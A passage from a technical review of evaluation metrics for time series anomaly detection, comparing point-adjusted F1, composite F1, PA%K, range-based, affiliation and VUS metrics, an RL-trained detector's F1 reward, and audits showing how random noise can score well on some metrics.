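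On network traffic, F1 rose from 0.102 to 0.971, while ROC-AUC moved only from 0.736 to 0.737. On two datasets, the test set's composition accounts for most of the final F1 score. With only 5% of the normal data left, anomalies make up about 83% of the network test set, so flagging everything as anomalous would give an F1 of 0.91. On the heart data, flagging everything would give 0.87, the same as the trained detector in the third row.

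The last step adds only 0.02 to 0.03, but the thresholds in the second and third rows already depend on test labels, because they flag exactly as many examples as there are anomalies. The small increase therefore doesn't show that best-F1 thresholds are harmless.

In time series, researchers can change the prevalence of anomalies by cutting a recording or removing an event. The detector from the example would have an F1 of 0.74 on the version of SWaT with 12.1% prevalence and 0.57 on the version with 4.65%. That gap is bigger than many of the improvements that papers report for new networks.

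Fourure and colleagues recommend replacing F1 and PR-AUC with ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on prevalence. That is a good reason to prefer ROC-AUC when comparing results from different test sets. But two detectors run on the same test set face the same prevalence, so prevalence cannot explain why one has the higher F1. The operator also has to work with the real prevalence, which PR-AUC reflects and ROC-AUC does not. A useful comparison across datasets could report each detector's F1 next to the F1 from flagging every reading, since several trained detectors in the fish-farm study scored below that baseline.

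### Training on the metric itself

Most networks are trained without the evaluation metric, but AnomaMind's training comes close to using it. AnomaMind combines several language models to find anomalies in a series. General-purpose models pick out suspicious regions from a graph and inspect them with numerical tools. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then uses this evidence to label intervals as anomalous. Tao and colleagues trained this smaller model first on examples of the task, then with reinforcement learning. For each case, the model produces eight answers, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely.

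The reward depends on whether the window contains a labelled anomaly. If P is the set of flagged points and Y the set of anomalous points, a correctly formatted answer earns

- 2|P ∩ Y| / (|P| + |Y|) when the window contains an anomaly, which is the point-wise F1
- 1 / (|P| + 1) when the window is normal

An answer in the wrong format earns −1, and one with extra text after the list of intervals earns 0.

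A model could learn to exploit weaknesses in this reward. If a window contains one anomaly of 100 points and another of a single point, flagging only the long one earns 0.995, so also finding the short one adds almost nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on timing. Flagging the last 50 points of a 100-point anomaly earns the same 0.67 as flagging the first 50, although only the earlier alarm gives an operator time to react.

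On a normal window, one falsely flagged point cuts the reward from 1 to 0.5, while extending a false alarm from nine points to 99 lowers it by only 0.09. The reward also implicitly determines how sure the model should be before it flags an anomaly. Suppose the model knows exactly where an anomaly of n points would be, but is unsure whether it is real. Flagging it earns more on average than giving an empty answer if the probability that it is real exceeds n/(2n + 1). This threshold is one third for a single point and almost one half for a long interval. An operator for whom false alarms are a serious problem might want a much higher threshold.

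Reinforcement learning raised AnomaMind's average point-wise F1 over the four datasets from 0.700 to 0.789. Range-wise F1, which was not part of the reward, rose by a similar amount, from 0.782 to 0.861, so there is no sign of a Goodhart effect here. However, both metrics depend on how well the flagged intervals overlap the labels, so this test isn't very demanding and wouldn't reveal late alarms.

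One AnomaMind result, on WSD, comes closer to the expected pattern. A version that used only general-purpose models had a point-wise F1 of 0.646 and a range-wise F1 of 0.777. The version trained on WSD alone had a higher point-wise F1 (0.697) but a lower range-wise F1 (0.721). But the two versions use different language models to make the final predictions, so the reward may not be the cause. WSD also provided only 178 training windows. The version trained on all four datasets did better on both metrics, with a point-wise F1 of 0.805 and a range-wise F1 of 0.842.

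A stronger test would be to save the model at regular intervals during reinforcement learning and measure its delay, missed short events and false alarms per day at each stage. If point-wise F1 kept rising while these got worse, the reward would be the likely cause. Tao and colleagues plot the reward as it rises during training, but that plot can't show problems in anything the reward doesn't measure.

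## What do the replacement metrics reward?

The metrics proposed to replace PA-F1 differ mainly in how much of an anomaly a detector must flag to get credit, and in how they treat alarms that fall close by. A small example makes the differences visible. A recording has 100 time points, with one anomaly at points 41 to 60:

- Detector A flags points 10, 50 and 90, so it has one hit and two false alarms.
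- Detector B flags points 41 to 70. It catches the whole anomaly but carries on for ten points too long.
- Detector C flags points 61 to 80, starting just as the anomaly ends.

Point-wise F1 is 0.087 for A, 0.80 for B and 0 for C. Point adjustment raises A's score to 0.952 and leaves the others unchanged. A then ranks above B, although two of A's three alarms are false and B's only alarm is correct.

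### Composite F1

Garg and colleagues' composite F1 is the harmonic mean of two quantities that count different things:

- Precision = correctly flagged points / all flagged points
- Event recall = events with at least one flagged point / all events

A has a precision of 1/3 and an event recall of 1, so its composite F1 is 0.50. B gets 0.80 and C gets 0, so the order is sensible again. This example differs from PA-F1 only in that precision no longer includes points A never flagged.

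A detector gets a perfect composite F1 by flagging one point in each event and nothing else. Flagging more of an event doesn't raise recall, and it raises precision only if there are false alarms to dilute. That dilution is a weakness because a detector that flags all of an easy 1,000-point event can add 100 isolated false alarms elsewhere and still have a precision of 0.91.

On SWaT, Garg and colleagues measured a composite F1 of 0.12 for random scores and 0.70 for their best detector. On the water circulation dataset SKAB, random scores got 0.54 and the detector got 0.56. Because 37% of SKAB's points are anomalous, flagging every point already gives 0.54, so a mediocre detector scores little higher than a trivial one. Point-wise F1 was no better at separating the detector from random scores on SKAB.

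### PA%K

PA%K keeps point adjustment but sets an entry requirement. It credits a whole anomaly segment S only if

(flagged points in S) / (all points in S) > K/100

If a detector flags no more than K% of an anomaly, only the points it flagged count. K = 0 gives ordinary point adjustment, and K = 100 gives point-wise F1. With K = 20, A stays at 0.087 because it flagged only 5% of the anomaly, while B stays at 0.80.

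A detector's score rises most when it flags just enough points to pass the requirement. If A had flagged four points of the anomaly instead of one, with the same two false alarms, it would have scored 0.31 at K = 20. A fifth correct flag would raise its score to 0.95, and more would add nothing.

Kim and colleagues tested PA%K on SWaT with random scores and a trained autoencoder, raising K from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The autoencoder's F1 stayed high throughout, while the random scores' F1 fell quickly. The area under the curve of F1 against K was 0.88 for the autoencoder and 0.41 for the random scores.

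Even 0.41 is generous to noise, since flagging everything gives about 0.22 at every K. In a long segment, random scores flag nearly the same share of points as they do elsewhere. To get past the requirement, they have to flag slightly more than K per cent of the whole recording. They then get credit for every long segment, at the cost of false alarms on K per cent of normal points. With prevalence π and K written as a fraction,

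F1 ≈ 2π / (2π + (1 − π)K)

At SWaT's prevalence of 12.1%, this gives 0.73 for K = 10%, 0.58 for K = 20% and 0.36 for K = 50%. The average over all K is 0.42, very close to the measured area. Noise can therefore still score 0.58 on SWaT if a paper reports only K = 20%.

The experiment shows that PA%K can separate one trained network from noise on one dataset, but it doesn't test whether PA%K ranks trained detectors correctly. Kim and colleagues recommend using PA%K alongside existing metrics and note that the same adjustment can be applied before computing ROC-AUC or PR-AUC.

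### Range-based precision and recall

Operators differ in what they need from an alarm, and Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, designed a metric that they can adapt. Its recall for a single event is

recall = α × E + (1 − α) × γ × ω

E is 1 if the detector flagged any point of the event, and 0 otherwise. ω is the flagged share of the event, with each point weighted by its position. γ is 1 if a single run of flags overlaps the event, and can be lower if several separate runs do. The user sets α, between 0 and 1, to weight detection against coverage. Overall recall is the average over events, so a long event counts no more than a short one.

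Precision instead scores each unbroken run of flags by the share that lies inside an anomaly, multiplied by a similar γ, and averages these scores over the runs. It has no term for detection alone.

The position weights come from a bias function δ. Suppose a detector flags the first five points of a 20-point event. With a flat bias, ω is 0.25. A front-end bias, with weights falling from 20 at the first point to 1 at the last, raises ω to 0.43, and a back-end bias, which reverses those weights, lowers it to 0.07. Tatbul and colleagues suggest a front-end bias for cancer detection, where an early response matters, and a back-end bias for irreversible actions such as firing a missile. A bias towards the middle could suit a self-driving car, which should brake neither too early nor too late.

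Tatbul and colleagues use α = 0, γ = 1 and a flat bias by default in their experiments. With these settings, A, B and C have the same F1 as under point-by-point scoring. Raising α to 0.5 gives A an F1 of 0.41, and raising it to 1 gives A 0.50, the same as its composite F1. B's F1 stays at 0.80 for all three values of α.

Wagner and colleagues found two faults in this scheme. One is that precision gives every run of flags the same weight, so a detector can raise its precision by breaking up its correct alarms. Suppose a detector flags every other point of the anomaly in the example, from 41 to 59, and then every point from 61 to 100. It has ten correct runs and one false one, so its precision is 10/11, or 0.91, although only 10 of its 50 flagged points are correct. Wagner and colleagues weight each run by its length, which lowers the precision to 0.20. Their version equals point-wise precision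 unless a run of flags spans more than one anomaly.

The other fault is that recall can rise when the threshold does. Tatbul and colleagues suggest 1/x as a typical choice for γ, where x is the number of separate runs that overlap the event. Take a 20-point event with two runs of flags, one of ten points and one of two. Recall is ½ × 12/20 = 0.30. If a higher threshold removes the short run, recall goes up to 10/20 = 0.50, even though the detector now finds less of the event. With a flat bias, Wagner and colleagues replace γ with

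γ = ((L − 1)/L)ⁿ⁻¹

where L is the event's length and n the number of runs. Recall then falls from 0.57 to 0.50, as it should. The fault doesn't arise with γ = 1, but in that case recall carries no penalty for fragmentation at all.

Wagner and colleagues used the corrected F1 to tune and compare 28 deep detectors on 21 datasets, using separate parts of the test data for tuning and evaluation. GDN came second overall, Anomaly Transformer 27th and NCAD last. These rankings agree well with Sehili and Zhang's results without point adjustment. LSTM-AE, a recurrent autoencoder from 2016, came first on the server data.

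The case for this metric over point-wise F1 is weaker. Wagner and colleagues compare two detectors on one recording. The first detector's scores rise and fall smoothly over each anomaly, while the second's fluctuate and also spike outside the anomalies. The corrected F1 ranks the first detector higher and point-wise F1 ranks the second higher. Wagner and colleagues judge the corrected F1's ranking closer to their intuition, but an operator who needs only one prompt alarm might not care about smoothness.

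### Affiliation F1

None of the metrics above gives C any credit, though it reacts immediately after the anomaly. If the label ends a few points too early, or the detector works on windows that lag behind the event, C may have found something real. Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022), in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, therefore replace overlap with distance in time. Their calculation has four steps:

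1. Assign every time point to its nearest anomaly. This divides the recording into zones, one per event.
2. Within each zone, measure how far each flagged point is from the event, for precision. For recall, measure how far each point of the event is from the nearest flag.
3. Convert each distance into a probability, namely the chance that a single flag placed at random in the zone would be at least that far away. A distance of zero gives 1.
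4. Average the probabilities within each zone, and then over zones. Zones without any flags don't count towards precision, but their events have a recall of 0.

The example has one zone of 100 points, with a 20-point event in the middle. For precision, a flagged point outside the event, at distance d from it, has a probability of 1 − (20 + 2d)/100. For recall, an event point at distance d from the nearest flag has a probability of 1 − 2d/100.

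B's 20 correct points each count 1. Its ten surplus points are five time steps from the anomaly on average, so they count 0.70 each. Precision is (20 + 7)/30 = 0.90, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.95. C's flags are ten steps away on average, so its precision is 0.60. The event's points are also ten steps from C's first flag on average, so its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.69. A has a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.62.

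| | A | B | C | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise F1 | 0.087 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| PA-F1 | 0.952 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Composite F1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 0.087 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Range-based F1, α = 0 | 0.087 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Affiliation F1 ranks C, which misses the anomaly completely, above A, which hits it. C also scores almost exactly the same as a detector that flags everything. Such a detector has a precision near 0.5, which Huet and colleagues interpret as no better than a random guess, but its recall is 1, so its F1 is close to 0.7. A reader used to point-wise F1 could easily mistake that for a respectable result.

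A's score depends heavily on where its two false alarms fall. Its F1 would be 0.90 if both were right beside the anomaly and about 0.5 if both were at the ends of the recording. Scores also depend on the length of the recording. If the same anomaly lay in the middle of 10,000 points, C's flags would be closer to it than almost any random flag, and C's F1 would be 0.997. Near misses can therefore score almost perfectly on long series with a single short anomaly.

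A single flag at the centre of the 20-point event has a recall of 0.90, while one at its start has 0.80, because the centre is closer to the rest of the event. Few operators would want the later flag to score higher. Wagner and colleagues object that the metric favours the centre and doesn't distinguish alarms before the event from alarms after it. They would correct inaccurate labels in the dataset instead of making the metric more lenient.

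Huet and colleagues address a real problem, though, as their results on SWaT show. Isolation Forest, a method based on random splits of the data, had a higher point-wise F1 than a neural network (0.43 against 0.35) but a much lower affiliation F1 (0.64 against 0.83). Compared event by event, the network did better on 21 of the 35 attacks and worse on two. Affiliation makes this comparison easy because the distances from step 2 are in seconds or minutes and each belongs to a particular event.

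*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that affiliation recall meets none of its formal criteria. The counterexample is an event with no flags in its zone, which gets a recall of minus infinity under the paper's version of the formula. Huet and colleagues' definition gives such an event a recall of 0, so the objection is more about an edge case in the formula than about how the metric works in practice.

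### VUS-ROC and VUS-PR

A detector's scores can also lag behind the labels, and ordinary areas under the curve may punish this severely. Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues (2022), in *Volume Under the Surface*, show a heart recording where shifting the scores by a quarter of the anomaly's length moves PR-AUC between 0.75 and 0.50. Their two metrics, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR, add a tolerance zone around each anomaly and don't require a threshold:

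1. Choose a buffer width ℓ and extend each anomaly by ℓ/2 on both sides. A point in the buffer, at distance d from the anomaly, gets the label √(1 − d/ℓ). The label falls from 1 at the anomaly's edge to 0.71 at the end of the buffer, then drops to 0.
2. At a given threshold, count flagged points in fractions. A flagged point with a label of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the true positives and 0.2 to the false positives.
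3. Calculate precision as usual. For recall, divide the true positives by the average of the original and the extended label totals, then multiply by the share of events detected.
4. Repeat for all thresholds and take the area under the ROC or precision–recall curve.
5. Repeat for buffer widths from 0 up to a maximum. The areas form a surface, and the volume under it is, in effect, their average.

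VUS rises when a detector gives high scores in and around the anomalies. Because of the factor in step 3, it also rises when the detector gives a high score somewhere in every event. How an operator would set the threshold does not affect VUS.

VUS rates a whole ranking of time points, so the flags of A, B and C provide only one point on each curve. Even a single buffer width shows that the buffer can give B an advantage over a detector that flags exactly the labeled points, 41 to 60. With a width of 20, B has a precision of about 0.95 and a recall of about 1. The exact detector has a precision of 1 but a recall of only about 0.70, because it leaves the buffer unflagged. If the flags are used as scores of 0 and 1, B has a larger PR area than the exact detector at this width, but a smaller one at a width of 0. The wider the largest buffer in the average, the more B gains on the exact detector.

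*DQE* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a detection lengthened step by step past the end of an anomaly. VUS-ROC rose from 0.67 for the best-aligned detection to 0.83 for a much longer one before it fell, and VUS-PR rose from 0.37 to 0.51. PATE, another metric that gives credit for near misses, rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73. Rewarding a little overshoot may be reasonable if the labels are too narrow, but the scores don't show whether they are.

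C's score depends on whether hits in the buffer count as detecting the event. At a width of 20, C has a precision of about 0.4 and a recall of about 0.3 before the factor for detected events is applied. Read literally, the published formula then multiplies recall by zero, because C never touches the anomaly itself. But in Li and colleagues' tests, near misses got credit, and closer ones got more, which suggests that the software also counts hits in the buffer.

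Paparrizos and colleagues call VUS parameter-free, but someone still has to set the largest buffer width. It defaults to the period of the series, such as the length of one heartbeat. They acknowledge that different methods can estimate slightly different periods, and that some series have several periods.

### Newer proposals

*Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector* (Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) proposes balanced point adjustment because PA-F1 treats hits and false alarms unequally. The method still extends a correct flag to the whole anomaly, but it also widens each false flag into an "island" of false positives. With islands of 20 points, A's two false flags become about 40 false positives, and its F1 drops from 0.952 to 0.50. When the islands are as long as the anomaly, random scores do about as well as flagging everything.

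Real anomalies vary in length, which makes the island width hard to choose. Most of SWaT's attacks last between about 100 and 1,700 points, but the longest lasts more than 35,000. Islands of 600 points would do little to offset the credit for flagging that attack once. Islands can also extend into the anomaly. In the example, those around C's flags reach back to about point 51, so C gets an F1 of about 0.33 for an anomaly it never flagged, while B's F1 drops to 0.67.

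DQE, published in March 2026, tries to correct several faults at once. Li and colleagues constructed a case in which one detector covered a single anomaly completely and missed the others, while another flagged a short part of every anomaly. The first detector scored 0.33 on both point-wise F1 and PA%K, and the second scored 0.05 on both. On DQE, the first scored 0.20 and the second 1.00. In another case, two detectors had the same total length of false alarms, but one spread them over many separate alerts. Both scored 0.72 on affiliation F1, but on DQE the detector with fewer alerts scored 0.68 and the other 0.54.

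To do this, DQE divides the time around each anomaly into the anomaly itself, a near-miss zone on either side, and the rest. Any flag inside the anomaly counts as full detection. False alarms further away lower the score according to their total length and how randomly they are scattered. Near misses get

(1 − η/N) × (1 − ξ/N) × (1 − ζ/N)

where η is the distance of the closest alarm from the anomaly, ξ the average distance, ζ the total length of the alarms and N the length of the near-miss zone on one side. C has η = 0, ξ = 10 and ζ = 20. With N = 20 its near-miss score is 0, and with N = 40 it is 0.375.

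DQE also averages over the full range of thresholds. Li and colleagues argue that PR-AUC doesn't account for how wide a range of thresholds works well. In their example, one detector performs well only at thresholds between 0.994 and 1, and another between 0.223 and 1, yet the first has the higher PR-AUC. A wide range is useful to an operator who has to set a threshold in advance. But if the thresholds are evenly spaced, as this comparison implies, a researcher could change a detector's DQE just by stretching its scores, for example by taking their square root. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC wouldn't change, because the time points would stay in the same order.

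### Free parameters

Most of these metrics leave something for the user to set, and in the example the settings matter a great deal:

| Metric | Left to the user | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PA%K | K | A scores 0.952 for K below 5 and 0.087 from 5 up |
| Range-based F1 | α, γ and the bias function δ | A scores 0.087 with α = 0 and 0.50 with α = 1 |
| VUS-PR | Largest buffer width | B gains on an exact match as the width grows |
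| Balanced point adjustment | Island width | A scores 0.95 with islands of one point and 0.50 with 20 |
| DQE | Length of the near-miss zone | C's near-miss score is 0 for a length of 20 and 0.375 for 40 |
| Composite F1, affiliation F1 | Nothing in the formula | A longer recording lifts C's affiliation F1 from 0.69 to 0.997 |

All of them except VUS and DQE also need a threshold, which researchers can still choose on the test labels.

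Some of this freedom is justified. A hospital and a missile base need different bias functions, and Kim and colleagues suggest a higher K for datasets with reliable labels. But the freedom becomes a problem when a researcher chooses the setting after seeing the results. A low K raises every detector's score, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a detector is good. K can also change which detector scores higher. Suppose one detector flags three points of a 20-point anomaly with no false alarms, and another flags eight points with five false alarms. The first scores 1.00 at K = 10 but only 0.26 at K = 20, while the second scores 0.89 at both. If a paper reported only one of these settings, readers couldn't tell that the ranking reverses at the other.

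Range-based F1 has even more settings to choose from. With four bias functions, three values of α and two forms of γ, recall alone can be computed in 24 ways for the same detector. Tatbul and colleagues also suggest using their metric as a training objective, in which case these settings would affect the network itself as well as its score.

Kim and colleagues recommend taking the area over all values of K for anyone who wants to avoid choosing one. This prevents picking a favourable value, but the average includes settings that don't match what the operator needs. Huet and colleagues prefer a metric with no settings. Their formula could be changed to favour early alarms, for example, but they advise against it because, with so few labelled events, the choice of settings would be arbitrary.

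## Can detectors with no skill still score well on the replacement metrics?

A single run of random noise rarely matches a good detector on any of the replacement metrics. But the best of many noise runs on each series often matches a good detector on affiliation F1 and on metrics that use ROC curves. This happens much less often on VUS-PR and most other metrics that use precision, though there are exceptions on some benchmarks.

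### Noise against real detectors

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* used 22 metrics to score three real detectors, all forecasting models, and a set of random detectors on artificial series. The series had 5,000 to 50,000 points, of which 5% to 20% were anomalous. The random detectors flagged about as many points as were anomalous. Some flagged points in clusters and others flagged scattered points, and each type ran 20 times.

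| Metric | Real detectors | Random detectors | Chance that a real detector scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.853 | 0.675 | 1.00 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.727 | 0.488 | 1.00 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.717 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Composite F1 | 0.563 | 0.201 | 1.00 |
| PA%K | 0.558 | 0.216 | 0.97 |
| Range-based F1 | 0.516 | 0.156 | 1.00 |
| Point-wise F1 | 0.413 | 0.123 | 1.00 |
| VUS-PR | 0.392 | 0.128 | 1.00 |
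| PA-F1 | 0.702 | 0.664 | 0.78 |

Noise scored a high affiliation F1 of 0.675, but the random scores hardly varied, and nearly every real detector beat them. Affiliation F1 separated real detectors from noise better than any other metric by the study's measure of effect size, which divides the gap between real and random scores by their spread.

Luck could have had little effect under these test conditions. When noise is independent from point to point, its ROC-AUC has a standard deviation of about 1/√(12n), where n is the number of anomalous points. The series with the fewest anomalous points has 250, which gives a standard deviation of 0.018, so the best of 20 runs would score only about 0.53 on average.

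The taxonomy study also built "oracle" detectors, which are given the labels and place their alarms to raise the score. A high score for an oracle doesn't by itself reveal a flaw in the metric, because the oracle has the correct location of every anomaly. A revised version of the paper added real benchmarks and other detectors, including an autoencoder. On average, real detectors again beat noise on every metric except the Numenta benchmark's scoring rule and a metric based on the time between alarms and anomalies.

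### Affiliation F1 has a high floor

On real benchmarks, many published detectors have an affiliation F1 no higher than that of random noise. *SimAD* compared random scores with 13 earlier detectors on six datasets, including SWaT, WADI and PSM. The random scores had an average affiliation F1 of 0.692, higher than eight of the 13 detectors. The paper's own detector had the highest average, but it was only 0.748.

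Affiliation precision for noise is close to 0.5 for a simple reason. Suppose a single anomaly takes up a share π of the recording and lies in the middle. A randomly placed flag falls inside it with probability π and counts 1. Otherwise it counts something between 0 and 1 − π, depending on its distance, with an average of (1 − π)/2. The expected precision is therefore

π + (1 − π) × (1 − π)/2 = 1/2 + π²/2

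If random scores flag many points, every anomalous point has a flag nearby and recall is close to 1. On the six datasets, random scores had a recall of at least 0.97 and a precision between 0.51 and 0.55, so F1 was about 0.67 or slightly higher. On SWaT, their point-wise F1 of 0.211 implies that they flagged about three quarters of all points.

*SimAD* proposes to subtract this floor. If P is the affiliation precision and b the precision of random scores on the same dataset, the corrected precision is

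(P − b) / (1 − b)

Random scores then get zero by construction. Anomaly Transformer drops from 0.682 to −0.021 and DCdetector from 0.700 to 0.061, in line with their ROC-AUCs of 0.572 and 0.517. The lead of the paper's own detector over the runner-up grows from 0.03 to 0.17. This isn't suspicious in itself, because removing a floor of about 0.5 roughly doubles every difference in precision. A simpler version that sets b to 0.5 for all datasets is less effective, since random scores still average 0.115 and rank tenth of 15.

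### One attempt against forty-one

Lyu asked what happens when someone tries noise repeatedly and reports only the best result. The experiment used all 250 series of the UCR archive and 12 metrics, computed as far as possible with their inventors' own software. For each series, Lyu generated 41 scores with no information about the anomaly:

- ten series of independent noise
- ten random walks, which take a small random step at each time point
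- ten single spikes at random places
- ten trains of regular spikes
- one constant score

Lyu counts a metric as inflated on a series if the best no-skill attempt scores at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. The six are Matrix Profile, Isolation Forest, PCA, an autoregressive model and two methods that use neighbouring data points. The percentages below are shares of the UCR series.

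| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC-AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| PR-AUC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With one attempt, all of these metrics are clearly better than PA-F1. With 41 attempts, affiliation F1 does worse than PA-F1, which is inflated on about 76% of series. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR come from the same paper and the same software, but VUS-ROC is inflated on 131 series where VUS-PR is not, and the reverse never happens.

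Searching for the best threshold isn't the main cause of the inflation. Lyu also ran the test without that search, making every detector flag exactly as many points as were anomalous. Affiliation F1 was still inflated on 66% of series, compared with 9% for point-wise F1 and 8% for range-based F1.

Lyu presents this as the first independent audit of its kind, since most earlier tests came from people proposing a metric. Lyu counts the taxonomy study among those tests, believing that its lead author, Kaixiang Yang, also co-wrote *SimAD*. These seem to be two people with the same name. One is a master's student at Yunnan University and the other works at South China University of Technology.

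### Why smooth noise gets lucky

Most of the inflation in ROC-AUC comes from the random walks. A typical UCR anomaly lasts about 100 points in a recording of about 30,000, so a random walk changes little while the anomaly lasts. Its ROC-AUC then depends almost entirely on one thing, the share of normal points that score lower than the anomaly. If the anomaly falls at a random height in the walk, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of N such draws averages

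N / (N + 1)

which is 0.91 for ten. Lyu's pool had ten random walks per series, and the median ROC-AUC of the best no-skill attempt was 0.90.

This model reproduces Lyu's results for ROC-AUC quite well. The best real detector had a median of 0.99, so noise has to score about 0.89, which one random walk in nine will reach. Since ten of the 41 attempts are random walks, the model predicts inflation on about 3% of series with one attempt, 24% with ten and 69% with all 41. The measured rates were 4%, 25% and 60%. Someone who used only random walks would need about three attempts to pass 25%, instead of the 11 that Lyu reports for the mixed pool.

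Lyu attributes the wide scatter to each series having only one anomaly segment. The smoothness of the scores matters just as much. With independent noise, the segment contains about 100 separate draws that average out, so the standard deviation of ROC-AUC is only about 0.03 and the best of ten would average about 0.54. Real detectors that work on overlapping windows also produce smooth scores, so their results on a single anomaly depend more on luck than the number of anomalous points suggests.

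PR-AUC requires much more luck. Let r be the share of normal points that score higher than the anomaly. A detector can't flag the anomaly without flagging those points as well, so

PR-AUC ≈ π / (π + (1 − π) × r)

At the median UCR prevalence of 0.34%, a random walk that scores 10% of normal points above the anomaly (r = 0.1) has a ROC-AUC of 0.90 but a PR-AUC of 0.03. The median PR-AUC of Lyu's best no-skill attempts is also 0.03, compared with 0.51 for the best real detectors. To reach 90% of 0.51, a detector can score at most 0.4% of normal points above the anomaly. The corresponding limit for ROC-AUC is 11%. A no-skill detector can therefore still get a high PR-AUC by luck, but this is more than 25 times rarer than for ROC-AUC. On some of the 8% of series where PR-AUC was inflated, the real detectors scored close to zero, which made them easy to match.

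Random noise can score well on affiliation F1. The threshold search can always use a threshold that flags everything, which gives an F1 of about 0.67, and noise can score higher than that. The metric is based on the chance that a random flag would be further from the anomaly, so the F1 of a single randomly placed flag is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each attempt is another chance to land fairly near the anomaly, which is enough for a high score on a long recording.

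Lyu tested how far detections can be misplaced before each metric's score drops, by shifting the correct labels in time and scoring them as if they were a detector's output. Even at a shift of four times the median anomaly length, affiliation F1 stayed at 98% or more of the best real detector's score. Metrics that use ROC curves stayed above 90% of that detector's score up to a shift of twice the median length, and the other metrics did so only up to half the median length.

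### How far the result carries

Lyu chooses the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who runs a detector with ten seeds usually picks the seed with the best average over the whole benchmark, and averaging removes most of the luck. In the simple model, the average ROC-AUC of random walks over 250 series has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the best of ten seeds would score about 0.53 instead of 0.91. The large figures apply when a detector is tuned separately for each series, or when the benchmark consists of one recording, as PSM does.

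Lyu argues that inflation from noise is a lower limit on what researchers can gain by trying many seeds of a real detector, since the same luck adds to real skill. This seems doubtful, because two runs of one network share their training data and design. Their scores usually resemble each other far more than two random walks do, so there is less to gain from picking the best run. The experiment shows which metrics luck can inflate most, but measuring the gain in practice would require training many copies of real detectors.

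The 90% criterion is also easier to meet on metrics where noise already scores high. Independent noise averages 0.75 on affiliation F1 and the best real detector has a median of 1.00, so a score of 0.90 covers only 60% of the distance between them. A fairer criterion would require 90% of that distance, or about 0.975, which the median best attempt of 0.98 would still meet. On ROC-AUC the equivalent threshold is about 0.94, which the median best attempt of 0.90 would miss. Affiliation F1 therefore fails under either criterion, while the result for ROC-AUC depends partly on the threshold Lyu chose.

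The reference detectors include no deep networks, but this matters little for affiliation F1 and ROC-AUC on UCR, because the reference detectors already scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the series where noise matched them. On PR metrics, noise would have to match higher scores if the detectors were stronger, which would probably lower the inflation rates further.

Range-AUC-PR, a forerunner of VUS-PR with a single buffer width, uses precision but was still inflated on 52% of UCR series. The no-skill detector responsible was the constant score, whose median was about 0.51. Lyu sets the result aside because the real detectors scored so low on those series, with a median of 0.19, but that does not explain why a constant score did so well. This probably happens because the software draws a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to a precision near 0 at full recall, and the area under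 that line is about one half. If so, the fault lies in the calculation, and a real detector that gives many points the same score could also benefit.

Lyu repeated the test on five other benchmarks. The table shows the share of series on which the best of 41 attempts inflated each metric. PSM has only one series, so it can't provide a rate.

| | UCR | SMAP | SMD | MSL | NAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
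| Number of series | 250 | 40 | 28 | 22 | 52 |
| Median prevalence | 0.34% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| Affiliation F1 | 98% | 85% | 7% | 77% | 60% |
| ROC-AUC | 60% | 42% | 18% | 41% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 60% | 42% | 0% | 41% | 62% |
| VUS-PR | 8% | 5% | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 14% | 10% | 14% | 14% | 25% |
| Range-based F1 | 6% | 15% | 0% | 23% | 35% |

With a single attempt, no metric was inflated on more than 12% of the series in any benchmark.

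Inflation was small on SMD, where Lyu's real detectors scored highest. The number of anomalies probably also limits inflation, because SMD has about 12 anomalous segments per machine, and a random walk would have to be high during most of them to score well.

NAB is the exception in the other direction, with VUS-PR inflated on 13 of its 52 series. Prevalence may be one reason. By the formula for PR-AUC, a lucky walk with r = 0.1 scores about 0.53 at a prevalence of 10%, instead of 0.03. This overstates the effect, because anomalies that fill a tenth of a recording are too long for a random walk to stay level throughout. Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, since VUS-PR performed well on MSL, where prevalence is 6.6%.

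### ROC or PR?

Lyu's recommendation to prefer PR metrics seems to contradict Fourure and colleagues, who recommended ROC-AUC because it doesn't depend on prevalence. A random walk that ranks an anomaly above 90% of normal points illustrates both arguments:

| Prevalence | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Fourure and colleagues were concerned with comparisons between test sets, for which the right-hand column is misleading. The detector ranks the anomaly equally well in both rows, but its PR-AUC is about 16 times higher in the second row.

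Lyu's advice is about choosing among detectors on one test set, where it matters whether a high score could be luck and whether the alarms would be usable. In the first row, the ROC-AUC is 0.90, but the operator would have to check about 29 false flags for every correct one.

So ROC-AUC is better for comparing results across test sets with different prevalence, and PR-AUC is better for choosing a detector when anomalies are rare. More anomalies would reduce the problem that Lyu found with ROC-AUC. A random walk can easily have a ROC-AUC of 0.90 on one event, but it is very unlikely to average 0.90 over 250 recordings.

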